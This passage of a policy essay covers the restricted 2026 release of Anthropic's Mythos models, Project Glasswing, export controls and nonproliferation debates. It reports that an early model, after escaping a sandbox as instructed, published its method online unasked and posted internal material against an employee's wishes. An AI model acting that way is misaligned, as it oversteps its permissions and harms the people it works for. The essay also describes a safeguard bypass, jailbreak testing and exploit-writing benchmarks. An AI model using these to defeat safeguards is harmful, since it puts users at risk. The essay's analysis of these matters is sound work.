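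The bigger change was in building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

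The 181 Firefox exploits do not amount to 181 ways into a user's computer. When Anthropic turned the experiment into a formal test, nearly every successful run used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws, and in separate work it combined four flaws to get past both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

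Outside testers also found limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed in a simulation of a network that controls industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

### One day of checks before employees could use it

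Anthropic used to let employees use a new model as soon as routine tests during training looked good. Mythos Preview improved so fast during training that the company first restricted it to a small group for 24 hours. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks, such as replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The teams found no sign of consistent hidden goals. Wider internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

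The worst behaviour came after the 24-hour review. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, the model escaped from a restricted computer as instructed, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another time, it posted internal technical material publicly, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested long tasks enough, and that such a small group could not try the variety of things that employees later did. It still thought the review was worthwhile and planned to repeat it.

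### A decision the safety policy did not require

Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its hacking abilities, which Anthropic's safety policy did not formally track. The company thought the catastrophic risks that the policy did track were low. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, although it was quite uncertain about this. The policy alone would therefore have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone.

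The decision is somewhat better evidence of a safety motive because no written commitment forced it. But Anthropic had also made no commitment about how long the restriction would last, which safeguards would end it or who should get access in the meantime, so it decided these questions as it went along.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

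Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic monitored use for signs of attacks but did not block suspicious requests, because much legitimate security work looks like an attack.

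| Date in 2026 | Who got access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| Early June | Existing users could move to Mythos 5; the public got Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 |

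The June expansion added industries that were mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Later that month, a US export-control order interrupted access to Mythos 5.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

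Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The number of flaws drops sharply at each step from finding them to fixing them.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview reported as this severe | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that people confirmed as this severe | 1,094 |
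| Flaws disclosed to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Disclosed flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

People confirmed the severity of about 62% of the flaws they checked. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two measures differ slightly, but the larger sample suggests that the April figure overstated the model's reliability. Even so, 62% of 6,202 would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

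### Why a head start could help defenders

Anthropic expected other companies to build models like Mythos Preview soon, and expected some to release them without good safeguards. Until then, selected defenders could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to fix flaws before they ship new software. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now an important part of defence. The transition is the dangerous time, because software with decades of accumulated flaws is still in use and anyone with a good enough model can find those flaws.

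The plan works only if software makers release patches and users install them before attackers get a similar model. The partners also have to keep the model and its findings from attackers, and the maintainers of important software need access to the model or at least its results.

### How much of the head start defenders used

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It warned about the open-weight GLM-5.3 in late September, less than six months after Glasswing launched, so defenders probably had less time than Anthropic had predicted.

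Flaws were patched much more slowly than they were found. If maintainers fixed all 75 of the patched open-source flaws in the 45 days between the launch and the May update, and continued at that rate, they would have fixed about 290 by the end of September, or roughly 8% of the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm. The rate probably rose, since many of the reports were recent in May, but it would have had to be about thirteen times as high to fix them all by the end of September. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

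Customary disclosure periods also take up much of a short lead. Anthropic gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and allows up to another 45 days for users to install the patch before it publishes the details. A flaw reported after mid-May could therefore still have been within this 135-day period when the warning about GLM-5.3 appeared. Publishing sooner would be risky. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentions a test in which a Mythos model wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

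Companies that could fix their own code did better. Mozilla had its 271 fixes ready for a single release, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that total may include many minor flaws. Anthropic convincingly explains the speed by noting that a company can tell its own engineers to fix its code, whereas open-source projects often rely on volunteers.

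It is harder to judge whether the partners kept the model secure. They used it on Anthropic's servers or those of large cloud companies and never received the weights, so they could not have leaked them as Meta's approved researchers leaked LLaMA. Anthropic reported no leak by a partner in its May and June updates, but a company has little reason to publicise one. The June expansion roughly quadrupled the number of organisations that attackers could try to trick or bribe. At least one launch partner, Google, competes with Anthropic in frontier AI and could see what its rival's best model could do.

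Access remained narrow for most of the period. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Defenders outside the programme benefited when a partner fixed widely used software, but a hospital or small company could not use Mythos Preview on its own systems. Anthropic opened a much broader application process in October, after the warning about GLM-5.3.

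The head start gave large companies several months to repair their products, but it left volunteers with a long list of flaws that they had trouble working through. If Anthropic had spent more of its $100 million on people who write and review patches, and less on free usage, the head start might have protected more users. By June the company was planning to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

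### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic wanted to eventually sell the capabilities of Mythos Preview to everyone, but it first needed safeguards to stop attackers from using those capabilities. In April it planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough.

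The two statements are hard to reconcile. The safeguards had been through more than 1,000 hours of outside testing by launch, so they must have been nearly finished on 2 June. The earlier statement may have been too cautious, but customers and critics could not see what had changed in a week.

Fable 5 is a successor in the sense that it offers similar capability with stronger safeguards. It and the restricted version, Mythos 5, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers pass risky requests about hacking or biology, as well as suspected distillation attempts, to Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

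Using classifiers let Anthropic release a public version two months after announcing Mythos Preview, probably much sooner than if it had tried to train the dangerous knowledge out of the model. But classifiers don't make stolen weights less dangerous. They run on Anthropic's servers, so someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would get Mythos 5 without them.

The cyber classifiers cover the whole course of an attack, including scouting a network and moving through it, as well as writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests they stopped Fable from making any progress on such tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Other tests did:

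- Bug hunters found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, in over 1,000 hours.
- An outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short first round of testing.

The 1,000 hours of testing provide only limited reassurance. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 333 hours on average, there is still about a 5% chance that they find none in 1,000 hours. Ten people working full time would complete 333 hours in less than a week. Real attackers may be better or worse than bug hunters, but the test can't rule out that a determined group would succeed quickly. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak, so it wants to make them slow and expensive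 enough that it can detect an attack before anyone repeats it on a large scale.

The biology safeguards are less selective. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because the new model could do real laboratory planning and design work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and they outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable passes most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

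The average user triggers the safeguards in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist presumably triggers them far more often. The company planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology safeguards. This version would keep the cyber safeguards, so that a gene therapist, for example, would not also get an unrestricted hacking tool.

By November the split had become Anthropic's normal way of releasing its strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public version loses little on work that the safeguards rarely affect. The boundary between restricted and public models had also blurred. Without safeguards, the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 did better on one cybersecurity test than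 Mythos 5.1, which had been the strongest restricted model shortly before.

### OpenAI's models for approved users

In the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered two models only to users it had approved. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and GPT-Rosalind is a model for biology and drug research.

OpenAI started with a model the public could already use, GPT-5.4, and removed some restrictions for defenders it trusted. Anthropic started with a model the public could not use and added restrictions until the company was willing to sell it. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary users the new model sooner, but it depends on the public safeguards working from the first day. Anthropic's approach gave defenders a head start, because attackers had no public version to jailbreak.

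The biology programmes differ too. GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model, while Anthropic planned to give biologists its general model with one set of filters removed. A specialised model can be more useful in its field, but removing filters is simpler, and the developer can quickly restore them if a user abuses the access.

By June, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security work had become similar. According to Axios, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners. Outsiders can't easily tell whose restricted model is more dangerous. Anthropic lists scores on one cybersecurity test of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies used different tasks.

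### Is a restricted release just marketing?

Telling the public that a product is too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Anthropic's claims were also hard to check at first, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues partly solved this by publishing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company already had it in April. This prevents a company from inventing its discoveries afterwards, though it does not show that the flaws are serious.

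Mozilla's and Cloudflare's results are stronger evidence, since both companies checked the flaws in their own software. The Decoder also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who noticed that AI-written bug reports had suddenly gone from mostly useless to good. His observation supports Anthropic's warning about where AI was heading. It also suggests that Mythos Preview was less unusual than the announcement implied, because Linux developers were getting useful reports from people using other models.

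The publicity and the danger were probably both real. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the model and sold it the next day. Anthropic instead gave up two months of general sales, though it was short of computing power and might not have been able to serve many customers anyway.

### Who gets left out

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies. They could fix their products before anyone else, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to work with a model that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. A developer that chooses who gets access also has power over its partners, who may worry that they will lose access to the next model if they publish an unflattering result.

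After GPT-2, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would bring in a wider range of testers and make it easier for them to publish criticism. In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing, but in November the company was still running its own verification programmes.

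According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips that advanced AI needs. If rich countries restrict models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people elsewhere to use unapproved tools, depend on foreign companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules, which would make their use of AI harder to monitor. GLM-5.3 fits this prediction fairly well, because by September a defender whom Anthropic had turned away could download this Chinese model, which has weak safeguards.

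Gomes's argument is mainly about open-weight models, and it is compatible with a middle option in which governments or companies subsidise supervised access. Glasswing subsidised such access for its members. The June expansion and the October application process extended the programme, but a programme in just over 15 countries still left out most of the world.

Restricting a model also stops independent researchers from examining its faults, repeating its developer's tests or building on it. The Brown group gave this as one reason for copying GPT-2. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages and let outside groups, including METR and Epoch AI, test Mythos Preview before the announcement. That is much better than nothing, but Anthropic chose the testers and did not publish the details behind one of its central claims, that people, not AI, had produced the recent jump in capability.

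### Would open access help defenders more?

The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* uses Mythos as an example of how a well-meant delay might do harm. It argues that releasing a model has large benefits, and its author doubts that the risks outweigh them but admits this view could easily change. In cybersecurity, the case for openness is quite intuitive. Honest programmers far outnumber criminals, and they know their own software better than a distant partner of Anthropic does. With an open-weight model, they could also search private code without sending it to anyone.

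The usual reply is that an open-weight model helps attackers just as much, because they can remove its safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the customisation service that its developer sold, so keeping the weights secret does not solve the problem by itself. But a developer can refuse to let customers retrain a model it hosts, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy.

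Glasswing's results suggest that restricting a better tool for finding software flaws makes sense for a few months while repairs are the bottleneck. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet managed to report, and maintainers were asking for fewer reports. More people searching the same open-source projects would have lengthened the queue without fixing much. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so during such a backlog a better tool helps attackers more than defenders.

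The argument is weaker for organisations that can fix their own code quickly. They were ready to use such a model in April, but most had to wait until June for a public version that blocked much of the security work they would have used it for.

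## When a government decides who may use a model

Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing. Eight weeks after it announced the programme, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a role in such choices. By the end of June, officials had forced Anthropic's two best models offline and helped pick the first customers for OpenAI's.

### The executive order of 2 June

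The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking. It was to work as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this decision after consulting other officials.
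2. A developer can ask the government to check a model that is still under development.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but outsiders cannot check a decision based on classified tests.

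The order rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, and the economic adviser Ryan Baasch influenced this part. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days of access. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a 90-day review could have used up three-quarters of a typical lead. A 30-day review uses up a quarter, or less if the developer does its own testing at the same time.

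Other parts of the order could help defenders left out of Glasswing. Agencies had 30 days to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

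Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, after testing Fable's safeguards with the US government. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

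At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

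Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even checking everyone who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many businesses had connected Claude to their internal tools and automated systems, so a foreign contractor could be using Fable without ever visiting Anthropic's website. Although the order was about foreigners, the shutdown also cut off Americans, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

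Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the law applied to a model that customers only query remotely.

### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Amazon's technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

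Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got some of these requests past the classifiers, but nothing dangerous.

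This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is, because a strong model and a weak one may find the same flaws in easy code and differ only on hard code. Anthropic did not report trying the technique on harder targets.

Anthropic also objected to the decision itself, arguing that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, and by that evening officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift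 the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The government's reasons are only partly public. Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without explaining why he thought it was real. A senior official gave another reason, that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

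The two sides already had little trust in each other. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. That dispute may have made officials quicker to act. But they then met Anthropic's technical staff almost every day, which suggests that punishing the company was not their only aim.

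### How access returned

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it again. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

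The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for the testers' research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

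It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

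To make the next dispute easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. With such a scale, officials could have compared the finding with earlier ones before acting. But if developers write the scale, they also decide which failures count as serious.

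Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI initially limited its planned release of GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, to about 20 organisations at the government's request. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI gave a milder account in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

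OpenAI's own safety policy does not seem to have required the delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol stayed below the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The company complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Sam Altman's objection was narrower. According to TechCentral, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI would lose sales under any such system, but Altman's distinction is still useful because a government can test a model for dangerous abilities without deciding which companies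 may buy it.

CAISI evaluated the model, and the restrictions ended in July. Quartz (2026) notes that the government-curated customer list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. That review did not exist yet, since the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and a way to appeal, which companies that the government left off OpenAI's list did not have.

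### Fear of foreigners and fear of misuse

| Intervention | Legal force | Who had to wait | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Voluntary | Partners and the public, for up to 30 days | Hacking |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement with criminal penalties | Foreigners on paper, everyone in practice | Use by foreign military intelligence |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Request | Everyone not on the list | Hacking by criminals or hostile states |

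The June directive restricted access by nationality. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team could not. But a jailbreak prompted the directive, and an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. The technical fix was a classifier that ignores nationality. By the time the models began to return, officials seem to have cared more about whether they trusted an organisation than about its employees' nationality. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, and foreign employees of approved organisations could use it.

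A nationality rule is also a weak barrier against a foreign intelligence service, which can use an American intermediary or a false identity. The companies that distilled Claude had already done something similar with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nationality matters more if the developer hands over the weights, because the developer can then no longer cut off anyone's access to the model.

### Nonproliferation and sabotage

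*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the two fears separately. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, modelled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, for example by monitoring shipments and building location checks into the hardware. They would also protect the weights of the most capable models from theft and encourage developers to build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

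Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this to restrain a great power, which can build its own chips and models. For rival states they predict *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), which they model on nuclear deterrence. A state about to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone at risk if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Because every state knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance. They think the leading powers are already in this position.

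A government has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it might be able to copy the system. Suppose it thinks the project has a 30% chance of giving the rival lasting dominance. It puts the loss from that at 100 and the harm from sabotage, including retaliation, at 20. The expected loss from doing nothing is 30, so sabotage looks worthwhile. If the government had an even chance of copying the system in time to prevent dominance, the expected loss would fall to 15, and it would do better to wait. A developer that makes its prototype impossible to steal may therefore give a rival state more reason to destroy it.

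Secrecy has a similar drawback, because a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses. These measures could make an attack less likely or less deadly, but MAIM still requires governments to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. Researchers cannot agree whether open-weight models are four months behind or ten, even when they can test the models. A government relying on spies' reports could easily attack a harmless project or attack a dangerous one too late.

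### Using the delay to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But she thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability from them indefinitely would fail, and would require more and more intrusive surveillance as it failed.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, so only a few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But once someone has reached a given capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A terrorist who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. Toner writes that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster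 can often run on a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later.

If the cost of reproducing a capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, a system that first cost *C* will cost *C ÷ f^t* after *t* years. With made-up but plausible numbers, a $1 billion capability would cost $1 million after about six years if costs fell threefold a year, or after three years if they fell tenfold. A control that doubled the cost for everyone would delay the drop to $1 million by log 2 ÷ log *f* years, or about eight months in the first case and four in the second. Controls can therefore delay copying, but a government that wants to prevent it for decades would have to keep making them stricter.

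Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they need enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make. Toner imagines the amount needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors would have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even with this bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

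Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a period when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power and water companies to improve their security, get new defensive tools into common use and plan for recovery from a major attack. They could guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines faster. She supports modest delays in releasing dangerous capabilities because they lengthen the buffer. The executive order's clearinghouse and help for rural hospitals fit her approach well.

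The arrival of GLM-5.3 within six months of Mythos Preview supports Toner's claim that capabilities spread, but the backlog of unpatched flaws at that point shows how little time a buffer may provide. She concedes that a buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if several new threats arrive together. A 19-day ban on a model lengthened the buffer slightly at best, and for the first two weeks it also took Mythos 5 away from the people who were supposed to be using that time to adapt.

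Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She thinks chip controls can limit how many actors are able to train frontier models, and she does not apply her argument to the danger that AI systems escape human control. An adaptation buffer is little help to a developer that cannot control its prototype, because society has no experience of adapting to such a system.

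### China's draft controls

China's government has started to worry about losing control of its own companies' models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The ban would include AI systems that write and modify malicious code, and tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

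A large model's core technology would also need a licence if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10. The controls would cover weights, source code, model designs and training techniques. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model was thought to meet the computation threshold, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, met the parameter threshold. The ranking condition is vague because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify through popularity, safety or training efficiency as well as overall performance.

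The ministry's stated reasons resemble American ones. It warned that non-state actors or malicious groups could use such technologies against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and it wanted AI to remain under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, although Xi Jinping has described that protection as a matter of national security. So after defending distillation as a standard technique in July, Beijing was trying by October to stop foreigners from obtaining Chinese methods.

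The two governments differ over what counts as an export. The ministry's answers, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), draw the line as follows:

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, website or API | Not controlled |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Licence needed |
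| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Releases it as open source | Automatic licence possible |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not controlled |

The US government had treated a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export, whereas China would control transfers of the technology but not hosted access. The Chinese rule would be easier for companies to follow because they would not have to check each user's nationality. But it would not stop foreigners from distilling a Chinese model or misusing it through an API.

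The draft was still open to revision in mid-November, though companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. Because public technology is exempt, ChinaTalk expects the proposal to encourage developers to publish large models before the final rules take effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, although it may well have planned to do so anyway. Once the rules are in force, even an automatic licence will give officials a chance to learn of an open release in advance, and they could later make some licences less automatic.

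## Powerful models kept inside the company

A developer that never releases a model avoids both distillation and disputes with a government over who may use it. But its employees can still use the model, including to build the next one, and hardly anyone outside the company can test it.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and long independent tasks, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general capability index, it was only about a month ahead.

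Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. The scores fit specialisation best, but they don't rule out the fear of helping rivals, who would also want a model unusually good at AI research.

### Why a company keeps its best model

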